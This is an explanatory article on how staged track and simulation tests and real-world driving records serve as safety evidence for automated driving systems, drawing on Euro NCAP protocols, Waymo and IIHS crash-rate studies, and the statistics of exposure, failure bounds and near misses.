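# Staged and naturally occurring test scenarios as evidence for the safety of autonomous systems

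## What makes a test scenario staged or naturally occurring

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses its actions without a person directing each one. Evidence about its safety can come from staged trials or naturally occurring events. In a staged trial, a tester, maker or operator arranges a situation and records what the system does. A naturally occurring event arises in ordinary operation without anyone arranging it, such as when a driverless taxi meets a cyclist who has run a red light. Most of the published evidence and most of the vocabulary concern road vehicles.

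An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that performs the whole driving task while engaged, without a human driver. According to AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a vendor's summary of a United Nations technical regulation, that task includes perception, planning and control of the vehicle but not the choice of destination or route. The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions the system was designed for. A scenario is a described traffic situation. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) treats it as a sequence of scenes, each a snapshot of the road and everyone on it, and sorts scenarios by how much detail the description fixes. A functional scenario is described in plain words, such as "A child steps out from behind a parked car". A logical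 scenario adds ranges, such as a car speed between 10 and 60 km/h. A concrete scenario gives every parameter one value. Testers can run only concrete scenarios, but they nearly always want to make a claim about a logical one.

### One situation, met in four ways

A pedestrian stepping out from behind a stopped vehicle is a familiar hazard in town driving, and testers who study it can differ widely in how much of the scene they arrange.

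On a test track, the tester arranges almost everything. Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026) describes one such test for new cars sold in Europe. It tests automatic emergency braking in cars with human drivers, but the same set-up would work for an ADS. A child dummy emerges at 5 km/h from behind two parked vehicles while the car approaches at one of six speeds from 10 to 60 km/h, and the laboratory times the dummy so that the car will hit it unless the car brakes. The track must be dry and nearly level, the wind below 10 m/s, and the background free of shapes that resemble the target. The dummy must resemble a child to sensors as well as to people. The developers of one model used radar and lidar (laser ranging) measurements to tune how it reflects, according to Just Auto's *Euro NCAP approves AB Dynamics child pedestrian ADAS test target*.

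Simulation replaces the dummy and the track with software. MathWorks, which sells engineering software, supplies the same obstructed-child crossing as a ready-made scenario. Simulation can also cover cases that are unsafe to test on a track. Euro NCAP leaves head-on collisions between cars out of the laboratory's regular runs because of the risk to people and equipment. A manufacturer that claims good performance in these collisions must support the claim with simulation or its own track data.

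On the morning of 23 January 2026, a car operated by the driverless taxi company Waymo struck a 9-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, in an event nobody had arranged. According to the preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), from the US federal accident investigator, NTSB, the car was travelling at 17 mph (27 km/h) past a line of stopped vehicles when she crossed from between two of them. It braked but hit her, causing minor injuries. In NTSB's account the vehicles were queuing at a stop sign, whereas in NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the opening notice of the US road-safety regulator's own investigation, the child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV. This small difference matters to anyone counting such events, because a staged trial is described before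 it starts, while a natural event is described afterwards by people who may disagree about which kind of situation it was.

The fourth way is to take a recorded event and run it again with something changed. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) does this with the Santa Monica collision. Waymo says its car slowed to under 6 mph before it hit a child, and estimates from a model that a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit the child at about 14 mph. The child's movement comes from the real collision, but the human driver is simulated, and Waymo made the comparison itself.

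### What there is to arrange

*Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) ranks test environments by how much control the tester has, from public roads (the least) through closed courses to simulation (the most). The ranking is right but incomplete, because "control" covers several things that a tester can arrange separately: the situation, its timing, its location, and what the system or its maker knows about the test.

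| | Situation | Timing | Place | Knowledge of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dummy on a track | Tester chooses it | Tester sets a collision course | Tester prepares it | Maker knows the list of possible runs, not which ones the laboratory will draw |
| Simulation | Tester chooses it | Tester sets it | Tester models it | Often complete, since the maker may run the simulation |
| Replay of a recorded event | Comes from the road, though someone picks the record | As recorded, until the new driver acts differently | Analyst rebuilds it from the record | Analyst already knows how the original ended |
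| Public road, nothing arranged | Arises by itself | Arises by itself | Operator chooses the service area | Nobody knows in advance |

Timing usually gets too little attention. Children often step into roads when no car is close enough to hit them. A laboratory that synchronises the dummy with the car removes these harmless cases and keeps the dangerous ones. This makes the test efficient, but it also means that the test's failure rate can't be used to forecast the rate on the street. Place is never wholly natural for a driverless fleet, because the operator decides where and when the cars run.

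Some tests are partly staged and partly naturally occurring. ETSC's *Euro NCAP* (2026) reports that in 2026 Euro NCAP began checking on public roads whether cars display the correct speed limit, which it had previously checked only on the track. In such a check, the tester can choose the route but does not control the signs or the traffic.

Staging one situation also means leaving out similar ones. Euro NCAP's *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026) adds three variations to the obstructed-child test: the dummy starts a quarter closer to the car's path, the two parked vehicles swap places, or the dummy walks out between them. The last is the closest to what happened in Santa Monica, but the girl there came from the far side of the road, out of the queue in the opposite lane. In Euro NCAP's frontal-collision tests, the child always comes from the near side. A car could therefore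 pass every version without being tested directly on the event that occurred.

### Exposure and conditional failure

How often a system fails in service depends on what it meets as well as on how it copes. Zhao and colleagues express this with the law of total probability. Divide everything the system meets in its ODD into classes of situation, numbered 1 to n. Let e be the exposure to a class, meaning the share of all encounters that belong to it, and let p be the conditional failure probability, the chance that the system fails once such a situation has arisen. Then the overall failure probability F is

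F = e₁p₁ + e₂p₂ + … + eₙpₙ

If exposure is a count per mile instead of a share, the same sum gives failures per mile.

Suppose a pedestrian steps out in one of every 10,000 situations that a car meets, and the car fails in one of every 100 such encounters. Suppose also that another driver cuts in once in every 100 situations, and the car fails in one of every 10,000 of those. Multiplying the two rates gives one failure per million situations for each weakness, so both contribute equally to the crash record. In track tests that stage these encounters, the car would fail a hundred times as often with pedestrians as with cut-ins.

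A staged trial provides evidence only about p. It can't show how often children step out in front of cars, because the laboratory decides how often to launch its dummy. Even the estimate of p applies to the laboratory's mix of speeds and impact points, which may differ from the mix on the street. Ordinary operation reflects both e and p, but it yields only the sum of their products. A fleet may have few pedestrian collisions because it brakes very well or because people seldom step out on the streets where it works, and the total doesn't separate the two. This matters when the operator moves the fleet to another city, where e will change even if p does not.

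The two factors are also less independent than the formula implies, because a system's behaviour partly determines its exposure. Waymo's comparison with a human driver takes the approach at 17 mph as given and covers only what happened after the child appeared. NHTSA is investigating whether the car showed appropriate caution before that, near a school at drop-off time with children about. A slower car might have met an easier situation, or none. Approach speed counts towards exposure if the "situation" begins when the child comes into view, but towards conditional failure if it begins at the edge of the school zone. Neither boundary is wrong, but the later one gives a careless approach no weight in p. A staged test that prescribes the car's speed uses the later boundary by design.

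Exposure also determines which kind of testing finds faults faster. Zhao and colleagues consider a system with one fault that appears in only one class of situation, and testers who remove the fault as soon as they see it. Staged testing divides its runs equally among the classes, while ordinary driving divides them in proportion to exposure. For example, with 200 runs and 20 classes, staged testing gives the faulty class ten runs. If that class makes up 1% of ordinary encounters, ordinary driving gives it about two runs, so staged testing is more likely to find the fault. If it makes up 30%, ordinary driving gives it about sixty and is more likely to find the fault. Testers therefore can't tell which method is better in a given case without some idea of the faulty class's exposure, e.

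### What a run of clean trials shows

A system that has never failed in testing may still have a substantial failure probability. Suppose each trial fails with the same probability p, independently of the others. The chance of n clean trials in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance has fallen to 5%, since any larger p would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. Solving for p gives

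p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

where the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is very nearly −3.

Fifty clean staged runs therefore put an upper bound of 5.8% on the failure probability. But a system that fails once in every 1,000 encounters will pass all fifty runs about 95% of the time (0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 0.951), and one that fails once in every 100 will pass them all about 60% of the time. With fifty runs, a tester can identify a bad system but can hardly distinguish a good one from a very good one. To lower the bound to one in 1,000, the tester needs almost 3,000 clean runs.

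Actual rating programmes use far fewer runs. For the daytime version of the obstructed-child test, Euro NCAP draws five combinations of speed and impact point at random. Five clean runs, treated only as independent draws, would put an upper bound of 45% on p. But the maker must predict the result for every combination before testing begins, and the random draws are used to check those predictions, so five correct predictions are stronger evidence than five passes without predictions. The rules on repeats weaken the evidence. When a standard run misses its prediction, the maker may pay for two more, and the combination passes if both succeed. If runs are independent, a car that misses its prediction one time in five would then pass a given combination 93% of the time instead of 80%.

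Treating test runs as independent is a strong assumption. Fifty runs at one speed on one dry afternoon come close to being a single run repeated, and Zhao and colleagues warn that the probability of failure may not stay constant after a software update or a change in the surroundings. A tester also cannot safely assume that a system that passes the hardest version of a test will pass the easier ones. Li and colleagues tested eight openly available autopilots to see whether passing a critical test implied passing less critical ones, and whether they showed a related kind of consistency within a manoeuvre. Most did not satisfy these properties.

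Still, a modest number of staged runs can replace a lot of driving. Suppose, again with an invented figure, that a car meets a pedestrian stepping out once in every 100,000 miles. A 6% upper bound on p then means at most six failures of this kind in ten million miles. To support the same limit from road driving alone, a fleet would have to drive about five million miles without one such failure, and showing a low rate of deaths would take far more miles. Staged runs can replace this driving only if the exposure figure is right and a foam child on a clean track is as difficult for the system as a real child in a busy street.

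Regulators want both kinds of evidence. The UN rules on automated driving adopted in June 2026 call for simulation, track testing and real-world trials (UN News, 2026), which leaves open how much each should count. One position is to rely on observed operation. In FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, an official of the FIA, the international motoring federation, said, "The true test of these systems will come from operational experience." Another is to rely on staged tests, which confront a system with rare dangers before anyone is hurt. A third is to keep the staged tests but weight each result by exposure, using importance sampling, a standard statistical technique.

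## The case for relying on observed driving

Advocates of relying on observed driving argue that staged trials contain only situations somebody thought of, while a fleet on public roads also meets those nobody anticipated. The fleet meets each kind of situation as often as it occurs on those roads, so the failure rate gives it the right weight even if nobody has identified it. The driving record also covers the whole service, including the remote staff who advise a car that can't make sense of a road closure, the mechanics who maintain its brakes and sensors, and the dispatchers who decide whether it goes out in a storm. A mistake by any of them can lead to a crash, but a braking test on a track involves none of them.

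In *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, all Waymo employees, call the on-road record the "gold standard" for assessing safety. One precedent they cite is the airbag. General Motors put the first ones on the road in the early 1970s, and some early designs endangered certain occupants. The estimates of airbags' harm and benefit come from what happened on the road. One attributes 320 deaths to airbag deployments up to the start of 2009, while NHTSA credits frontal airbags with saving more than 50,000 lives between 1975 and 2017.

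Jonathan Adkins, who heads the association of US state highway-safety offices, argues in Smart Cities Dive that people should therefore judge the technology by consistent data over millions of miles, not by one incident or a viral video. On that view, the Santa Monica collision is one event to weigh against all those miles.

### How many miles it takes

The denominator has to be very large indeed, as Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, showed for the research organisation RAND. They started from the US traffic death rate, which *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* gives as 1.09 per 100 million miles, and asked how far a fleet would have to drive without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its own rate was no higher. The bound for clean test runs applies here with miles in place of runs, so the distance m is about 3 divided by r, the death rate per mile:

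m = −ln(0.05) / r = 2.996 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars averaging 25 mph day and night would need twelve and a half years to drive the required distance, about 275 million miles. A single death during that driving would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

Those miles would show only that the fleet is no worse than human drivers. Showing that it is somewhat better takes many more miles, because the analyst must tell two similar numbers apart. Suppose a fleet really has 20% fewer deaths. Over 9.2 billion miles, human drivers would have about 100 deaths and the fleet about 80. Counts of rare events vary by roughly their square root, so a fleet with no advantage would still record 83 or fewer deaths about 5% of the time. The better fleet would record 83 or fewer only about two times in three, so even 9.2 billion miles might fail to confirm the improvement.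 Over 275 million miles, the expected counts are 3 and 2.4, which are too close to tell apart.

Kalra and Paddock estimated that testing would require hundreds of millions to hundreds of billions of miles of driving, depending on its aim. They concluded that test-driving alone could not provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before release.

More common events require far fewer miles. Jäger, Krolo and Jäger (2025), in *Approach for a reliability proof of autonomous vehicles compared to human drivers*, applied essentially the same calculation to human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco, who had one crash of any kind every 15,414 miles. They doubled that distance, reasoning that one of the two drivers is usually to blame, and found that a driverless fleet would need to drive about 92,000 miles without causing a crash to match them. For crashes with a meaningful risk of injury, it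 would need about 510,000 miles.

Scanlon and colleagues also dispute the unit behind the 275 million miles. Kalra and Paddock counted deaths per mile of all driving, but one fatal crash may involve several vehicles, and a driverless fleet's record includes each of its own cars involved. The fair human figure is therefore the number of vehicles in fatal crashes per mile. If there were, hypothetically, 1.5 such vehicles for every death, the requirement would drop to about 183 million miles, which is still the same order of magnitude.

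### What the driverless record shows

In 2016 the most experienced developer had logged about 1.3 million autonomous miles. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) is the newest peer-reviewed comparison with human drivers and covers 56.7 million miles. Waymo now applies the same methods to the longer record and publishes the results on its website, without peer review of each update. The table gives these newer crash rates per million miles.

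| Outcome | Waymo | Human benchmark | Rate ratio | Reduction, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 0.18 | 82% (79–85%) |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 0.18 | 82% (77–85%) |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.05 | 95% (85–99%) |

Waymo's percentages imply about 183, 80 and 3 crashes, compared with 1,024, 437 and 58 for human drivers over the same distance. The intervals, calculated from these counts, account for chance variation in Waymo's count but not for uncertainty in the human benchmark.

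Waymo built the benchmark from police-reported crashes and official mileage in the counties where it operates. It included only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road its cars use, left out freeways, and weighted each part of a city by the miles its cars drive there. It also corrected the injury figures by assuming that human drivers fail to report 32% of injury crashes, a national estimate that may not hold in these cities. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%. The airbag comparison has no such correction and still shows an 82% reduction, which suggests that the result doesn't depend on the correction.

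The serious-injury row is the most impressive but also the most fragile. Waymo counts a crash in that row only if a police report confirms the severity, and marks the case "unknown" if it can't get the report in time. If three such cases were confirmed, the count would double and the reduction would fall to 90%.

Results also vary by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with the benchmark's prediction of 404, and 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, compared with a predicted 169. They had 9 head-on crashes in which an airbag deployed, compared with a predicted 13, but that difference could be due to chance.

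Observed driving has not yet settled whether Waymo's system causes fewer deaths than human drivers, the comparison that matters most. At the rate Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have had about three deaths over 271 million miles, so even a perfect record would fall just short of their threshold. Waymo does not report deaths separately and says it lacks the miles for a significant result. It relies instead on staged evidence from a simulation of past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its system avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

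*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund, provides an outside check. It counts only the reported crashes that IIHS researchers judged a human driver would probably have had to report to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these over about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024. That is 1.28 per million miles, 68% lower than the human rate of 4.06, and chance variation in Waymo's count alone gives an interval of roughly 60% to 76% for the reduction. According to Collision Repair Mag, the rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles, 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin. The Austin figure means little, since human drivers would have had only about two crashes over the 555,000 miles that Waymo drove there.

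The gap between the two estimates is harder to explain in San Francisco, where IIHS found a 35% reduction and Waymo reports a 90% reduction in injury crashes. The estimates cover different outcomes and years, but they also use different human benchmarks. Waymo's human rate for San Francisco is 6.71 crashes per million miles, even though it counts only injury crashes. That is well above the 4.06 that IIHS calculated for all police-reported crashes across the four cities. Both comparisons favour Waymo, but the size of the advantage in a given city depends heavily on how the analyst calculates the human crash rate.

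Insurance claims are a third measure and don't rely on police reports. According to Waymo, its study with the reinsurer Swiss Re, which covered 25 million miles, found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than for human drivers. Compared with human drivers in recent vehicles, the reductions were 86% and 90%.

### Where the fleet drives

Operators choose where their cars drive and can begin with easy streets, so Feng Guo, a statistician at the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute, sees a potential selection bias in early results. In Virginia Tech's *Researchers work to create the ultimate driver's test for automated vehicles*, he argues that a fair comparison would put the automated system in the same kinds of situations ordinary drivers face. His team drew about 300,000 segments from recordings of human driving and selected test cases from them.

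Operators respond by weighting the benchmark by place, which corrects for some of this. Scanlon and colleagues report that an early driverless deployment in San Francisco kept to areas where the human crash rate was below the county average. After the commercial launch, the fleet moved into denser districts, and the human rate for the areas it drove in rose to more than 30% above the county average. A fixed county benchmark would have been too lenient at first and too strict later.

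But exposure depends on more than place. Waymo acknowledges that crash rates are higher late at night and that it can't adjust for this, because the official mileage figures are annual averages. None of its cities has much snow. Its cars may also take easier routes than human drivers do through the same district. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that the share of crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path was less than half as large for driverless cars as for human drivers. The cars may handle these turns well, or the route planner may avoid them, which would not protect passengers in a city where such turns are unavoidable.

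It also matters which human drivers the system is compared with. Waymo's benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, since nobody knows how many miles attentive ones drive. It is the right benchmark for estimating how a fleet changes the number of crashes in a city, but a careful driver can't use it to decide whether to let the car drive. The insurance study's comparison with recent vehicles accounts for the age of the car but not the state of the driver.

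### Software that changes as the miles add up

The statistics assume that the same system drives every mile. In a mailing-list message quoted in Jones's *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), Lorenzo Strigini writes that the inference requires an unchanging system used in an unchanging way. Driverless fleets meet neither condition. Waymo's totals combine every software release since it began, so they describe a series of related systems, some of which no longer exist.

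Scanlon and colleagues discuss several ways to divide the driving record. An analyst can evaluate each version separately, which gives a precise answer, but a single version may never gather enough miles. The analyst can also use a rolling window of recent miles, which stays current but mixes a few versions. Scanlon and colleagues also recommend fixing the window before looking at the results, because a company could otherwise pick the window that makes its results look best.

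Growth in mileage has weakened this objection for common outcomes. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Waymo had driven 170.7 million driverless miles by the end of 2025, so it added about 100 million in the following six months. At that pace, a software version in service for three months would cover about 50 million miles. Over that distance, human drivers would have about 190 injury crashes, 10 or 11 of them serious, which is enough to show a large difference in either rate. They would have only about 0.5 deaths, so no single version is likely to stay in service long enough to establish its own fatality rate. Any claim about deaths therefore has to include miles driven by earlier versions.

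### What the crash reports leave out

Most outside analysis of American fleets relies on the reports that operators must file under NHTSA's Standing General Order, last amended in 2025. Operators must report crashes above certain thresholds but not their mileage, so an analyst can't calculate any company's crash rate from these reports alone. Scanlon and colleagues knew of only one operator, their own employer, Waymo, that published enough data to do so. The case for relying on observed driving therefore rests largely on one fleet, whose results don't necessarily apply to others. Chen and Shladover (2024), in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, found that driverless cars from Cruise, then a rival of Waymo, crashed more often per mile in San Francisco than Waymo's did.

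Crash data omit some dangerous driving, such as a car illegally passing a stopped school bus without hitting anyone. Waymo's comparison with human drivers also excludes crashes in which its car made no contact, even if someone alleges that the car contributed, because police data on human drivers leave out such vehicles too. This rule treats both groups equally, but a car that stops abruptly and causes two others to collide behind it isn't counted, whether Waymo or a person was driving.

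The reports that do arrive need careful reading. Jang assembled 2,450 incidents from all operators and found several traps:

- Waymo enters "None" as the driver of a driverless car, while Cruise always entered a remote operator. A search for "None" between 2021 and 2024 returns 455 Waymo crashes and one other.
- A tow normally suggests a serious crash. Jang counted 791 crashes in which only the driverless company's car needed a tow and 159 in which the other party's did, because operators collect any car that can't resume driving by itself.
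- Operators write the narratives, and these often omit facts that the same form records elsewhere. For 18% of the crashes with an airbag deployment, Jang's coding judged the crash not reportable to the police because the narrative never mentioned the airbag.

The last point matters for the IIHS study, whose researchers also read narratives to decide which crashes were serious enough to count. They judged 22% of the crashes they examined to be police-reportable. Jang's method gives about 27% on a comparable set, including doubtful cases. If the higher share applied evenly to Waymo's crashes, the count would rise from 64 to about 79 and the reduction would fall from 68% to about 61%, which would still support the study's conclusion.

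Defenders of the driving record reply that under-reporting mostly makes driverless cars look worse in comparisons with human drivers. Human drivers report far fewer of their minor collisions, while driverless cars' sensors detect contacts that a person would ignore. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions with vehicles or objects, the impact changed the speed of the vehicles involved by less than 1 mph.

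Empty cars bias the figures the other way, because about half of driverless crashes involve a car with no occupants to injure. Among crashes above a severity threshold, Jang found an injury in 28% of driverless cases and 66% of human ones. When he counted only occupied driverless cars, the driverless figure rose to 44%, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap. Waymo answers that airbags in its cars fire whether or not anyone is aboard, and the airbag results are as good as the injury results. This is a strong reply about the crash rate, but it doesn't measure how badly passengers are hurt.

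Without mileage data, an analyst can still try induced exposure, which uses one kind of crash as a stand-in for distance driven. Jang used rear-end crashes, assuming that a car gets hit from behind in proportion to how much it drives. Driverless cars struck another car from behind only 0.12 times for every time they were struck, compared with 1.0 for human drivers. Scanlon and colleagues doubt that the method suits automated driving, because a system that does all the driving also affects how often others run into it. The IIHS results, which use real mileage, support this doubt. Waymo's rate of hitting another car from behind was 91% lower than the human rate, but its rate of being hit was also 40% lower, so being hit is a poor substitute for miles. Dividing the first rate by the second, each relative to the human rate, gives 0.15. This is close to Jang's figure, so the ratio itself looks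 sound.

### Who bears the risk while the record grows

Autonomous cars start to build a road record only once they are driving among the public. Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge that at first deployment the only estimates come from testing. Nobody can therefore rely on observed driving alone on the first day. The children and cyclists who share the street with the first cars also have not agreed to take part in the trial.

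The usual answer is to compare the risk with that of the driving the fleet replaces. Waymo cites a RAND model in which releasing a system slightly safer than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting years for a much safer one. But the model's result depends on the assumption that the first system is safer than human drivers, which the driving record is meant to establish.

Expanding a fleet gradually limits the harm if it turns out to be unsafe. If a new fleet were twice as dangerous as the human drivers in Waymo's benchmark, it would have about 23 injury crashes in its first 3 million miles, compared with 11 for human drivers, a difference that is hard to attribute to chance. Detecting the problem as clearly from serious injuries alone would take about 50 million miles, with about ten additional serious crashes. An operator or regulator who tracks the more common outcomes can therefore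 stop a dangerous fleet early. This approach fails for a defect that rarely causes minor crashes but occasionally causes a terrible one, and it is less effective when a faulty update reaches thousands of cars overnight.

### Near misses

The same reasoning applies to less severe events. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data (2020)* explains that these happen more often, so fewer miles are enough to estimate their rate. After 6.1 million miles with safety drivers aboard, Waymo could already detect moderate to large differences in the two mildest of its four severity classes. The counts in those classes included simulated collisions as well as real ones.

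Near misses are even more common. To count them, an analyst needs a measure of closeness, such as time to collision, which is the number of seconds until impact if both road users keep their current speed and course. Every encounter has a minimum time to collision, which reaches zero in a crash.

Simply counting near misses and multiplying by a fixed ratio of crashes to near misses assumes that the ratio is known and stable. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate a hundred-year flood from a few decades of river levels, tries to avoid this. The analyst keeps only the encounters closer than some threshold u, looks at how quickly they thin out as they get closer, and extends that pattern to zero. For a high enough level of danger, the theory predicts that the excess beyond the threshold follows a curve called the generalised Pareto distribution. The chance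 that an encounter inside the threshold ends in a crash is then

P = (1 + ξu/σ)^(−1/ξ)

where σ describes the spread of the close encounters and ξ the shape of the tail. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−u/σ).

In an invented example, a fleet has 400 encounters per million miles in which the time to collision falls below 1.5 seconds, and σ is 0.3 seconds. The method predicts 2.7 crashes per million miles if ξ is zero, 0.4 if ξ is −0.1, and 6.9 if ξ is +0.1. A modest sample of near misses may not distinguish these three values of ξ, yet the highest forecast is almost eighteen times the lowest. This sensitivity is a general weakness of extending a curve beyond the data.

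Such a forecast has to be tested against crashes that the analyst did not use to make it. A fleet operator could fit the curve to one period's near misses, publish the predicted number of crashes, and compare it with the next period's count. Waymo's present mileage is enough to do this for injury crashes but not yet for deaths, where the forecast would be most useful.

An analyst also cannot safely assume that the ratio of mild to severe events in human driving holds for an autonomous system. In Waymo's benchmark, human drivers have about 18 injury crashes for each serious one, while Waymo's cars have had about 61. Applying the human ratio to Waymo's 183 injury crashes would have predicted about ten serious ones, but Waymo has confirmed three. Another system could have more serious crashes than the human ratio predicts. A car that brakes late will have many near misses before its first serious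 crash, but one whose sensors fail to register a particular kind of object may hit such an object at full speed the first time it encounters one, with no earlier close calls of that kind.

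## The case for relying on staged tests

The main argument for relying on staged tests is that a tester can expose a car to a rare hazard before its first driverless trip, when no one on the street depends on the result, and repeat the test as often as necessary. An operator who waits for the road record learns about the hazard only when the fleet meets it.

Repeating tests also helps evaluate software that keeps changing. A new release has no road record of its own, but it can face the same tests as the last one. In *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*, Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022) describe how Waymo tests releases on a fixed set of simulated emergencies, which it aims to complete within several weeks of choosing a candidate release. They ran the set about ten times on the same software. In 95% of comparisons between runs, the collision score for a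 group of related scenarios differed by at most 1.5% of the number of scenarios in the group. A larger change between two releases therefore probably comes from the software.

Staging also makes causes easier to find, because a tester can change one thing and hold everything else constant. Before opening in San Francisco and central Phoenix, Waymo reran the whole set of scenarios in simulated light fog, so any new collisions would have come from the fog or from how the simulator represented it. In one group of pedestrian crossings, a new software release had more simulated collisions than its predecessor. The old software had braked lightly and passed close to the pedestrian, while the new one braked earlier and harder. The team judged the new behaviour more cautious and, since the release still met the pass criterion, left it unchanged. An outsider might want to see those runs before accepting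 that the release with more collisions was the more cautious one. But crash records could not have provided this comparison, because no two encounters on the street match so exactly.

The same scenarios can also rank different companies' systems, provided the companies share them.

The practical dispute is over how much staged evidence should count when a company decides to remove the safety driver. Hardly anyone proposes relying on staged tests alone. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), for example, presents the collision tests as one of several scenario-based programmes.

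### From operating domain to pass criterion

The usual procedure is scenario-based testing. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (Op den Camp and de Gelder, 2025), written for the Dutch research organisation TNO, describes it as a way to put the United Nations' test framework into practice. The procedure begins with the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which the system is designed to operate. If the system will never make an unprotected left turn, for example, testers can drop every scenario that requires one.

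Next they collect the scenarios that could arise in that domain. Experts can work out some of them, crash databases supply those that have already caused injuries, and recordings of everyday driving supply milder ones. Each source has gaps. Kusano and colleagues point out that crash databases contain little detail about the moments before impact and miss many collisions because nobody reported them. Naturalistic driving data fill some of this gap with video of crashes and near-crashes.

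Setting the parameters takes the most judgement. Kusano and colleagues give the example of a car that pulls out of a driveway into the path of an automated car in the nearest lane. Whether the road has two lanes in that direction or five hardly matters, so the testers need not vary it. The speeds, the free space in the next lane and any parked cars that hide the driveway may matter a great deal, so the testers vary those, using ranges from recorded behaviour. They can't try every combination. Covering every possible appearance of objects could alone make Waymo's list hundreds or thousands of times longer.

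The testers then decide where to run each concrete scenario. Simulation can run many scenarios quickly and safely, but its results are only as accurate as its models of sensors, vehicles and people. Op den Camp and de Gelder therefore want simulations checked against track and road tests, and they want the other tools similarly validated, including the dummies and the method of sampling parameters.

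The last step is to apply a pass criterion, which some requirements specify. For example, the UN regulation on automated lane keeping prescribes a following distance, so testers can check directly whether a car keeps it. The same regulation says the system must not cause collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable, so testers must also decide what a driver could have prevented. Op den Camp and de Gelder do not settle how to set that standard. One method they cite uses expert assessors' ratings of human driving, but its proof of concept covers only following distance on highways.

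Under ISO 34502, an international standard, testers can either set a maximum rate of hazardous behaviour or compare the system with a reference driver model, which represents a competent human's response to the same scenario. Waymo combines the two approaches by comparing its software with a reference driver over whole groups of scenarios.

### Waymo's collision avoidance tests

Waymo's programme covers emergencies in which another road user acts unexpectedly and Waymo's car must brake or swerve at once. It leaves out sensor failures, conflicts that the car itself starts, and collisions with bystanders that its evasive manoeuvre may cause.

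For San Francisco and central Phoenix, the team started from its scenarios for suburban Chandler, removed those with roundabouts, and searched its driving data for what was different in the new areas. Scenes with more than 20 pedestrians in a ten-second window were 50 times as likely in San Francisco, so the team staged pedestrians breaking out of a crowd. Scooter and skateboard riders travelling close and fast were 17 times as common in the new areas, so it added riders who suddenly leave a crosswalk. To account for double-parked vehicles, it added pedestrians who emerge from behind one or jump from the back of a delivery truck.

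Most scenarios began on a closed track, where drivers, sometimes using dummies, acted out the movements at a safe distance while an instrumented car recorded them. Engineers could then alter speeds or positions in the recording to create an emergency, and they ran the candidate software on the result in simulation. They built scenes entirely in software when recording was too dangerous or impractical, as with light-rail trains. To check the simulator, the team repeated about 70 scenarios on the track with the same software release and required the simulator to produce at least as many collisions as occurred on the track. This check works only with soft targets such as dummies of pedestrians and cyclists, so the 52% of scenarios that involve another vehicle have less direct support.

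The reference driver is NIEON, short for "non-impaired, eyes on the conflict". It represents a sober driver who is always looking at the danger, which no real person manages. Its response time t depends on r, the time the surprising event takes to develop from its first sign to its last:

t = a + b·r

Waymo fitted this line to recordings of human drivers who had their eyes on the road. Lowering a makes the reference driver quicker, and Waymo sets it lower for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists than for conflicts with vehicles because pedestrians and cyclists are more vulnerable. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues describe the rest of the model in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*. The driver either brakes, reaching a deceleration of 8.3 m/s² in just over a quarter of a second, or brakes while swerving left or right. The simulation tries all three options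 and keeps the best outcome, which no human driver can do.

Waymo sorts the scenarios into 35 groups by type of conflict and type of road user, and also into two broad classes, one for vehicles and one for pedestrians and cyclists. In every group and class, its software must have no more collisions than NIEON, and no more collisions in which the risk of serious injury exceeds a set threshold. The threshold is 5% for collisions between vehicles, 10% for an adult pedestrian and 1.5% for a child. Grouping prevents good results with cars from hiding poor results with cyclists. Within a group, the software can still do worse than NIEON in some scenarios if it does better in others.

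The team also chose scenarios that could separate good driving from bad. A scenario adds little to the comparison if NIEON avoids the collision easily or has no chance of avoiding it. The analysts therefore vary NIEON's response time, check that its failure rate changes detectably within each group of scenarios, and add scenarios to any group where it doesn't. Because the scenarios are selected this way, the collision count can't serve as a forecast, as with the timed dummy on the track.

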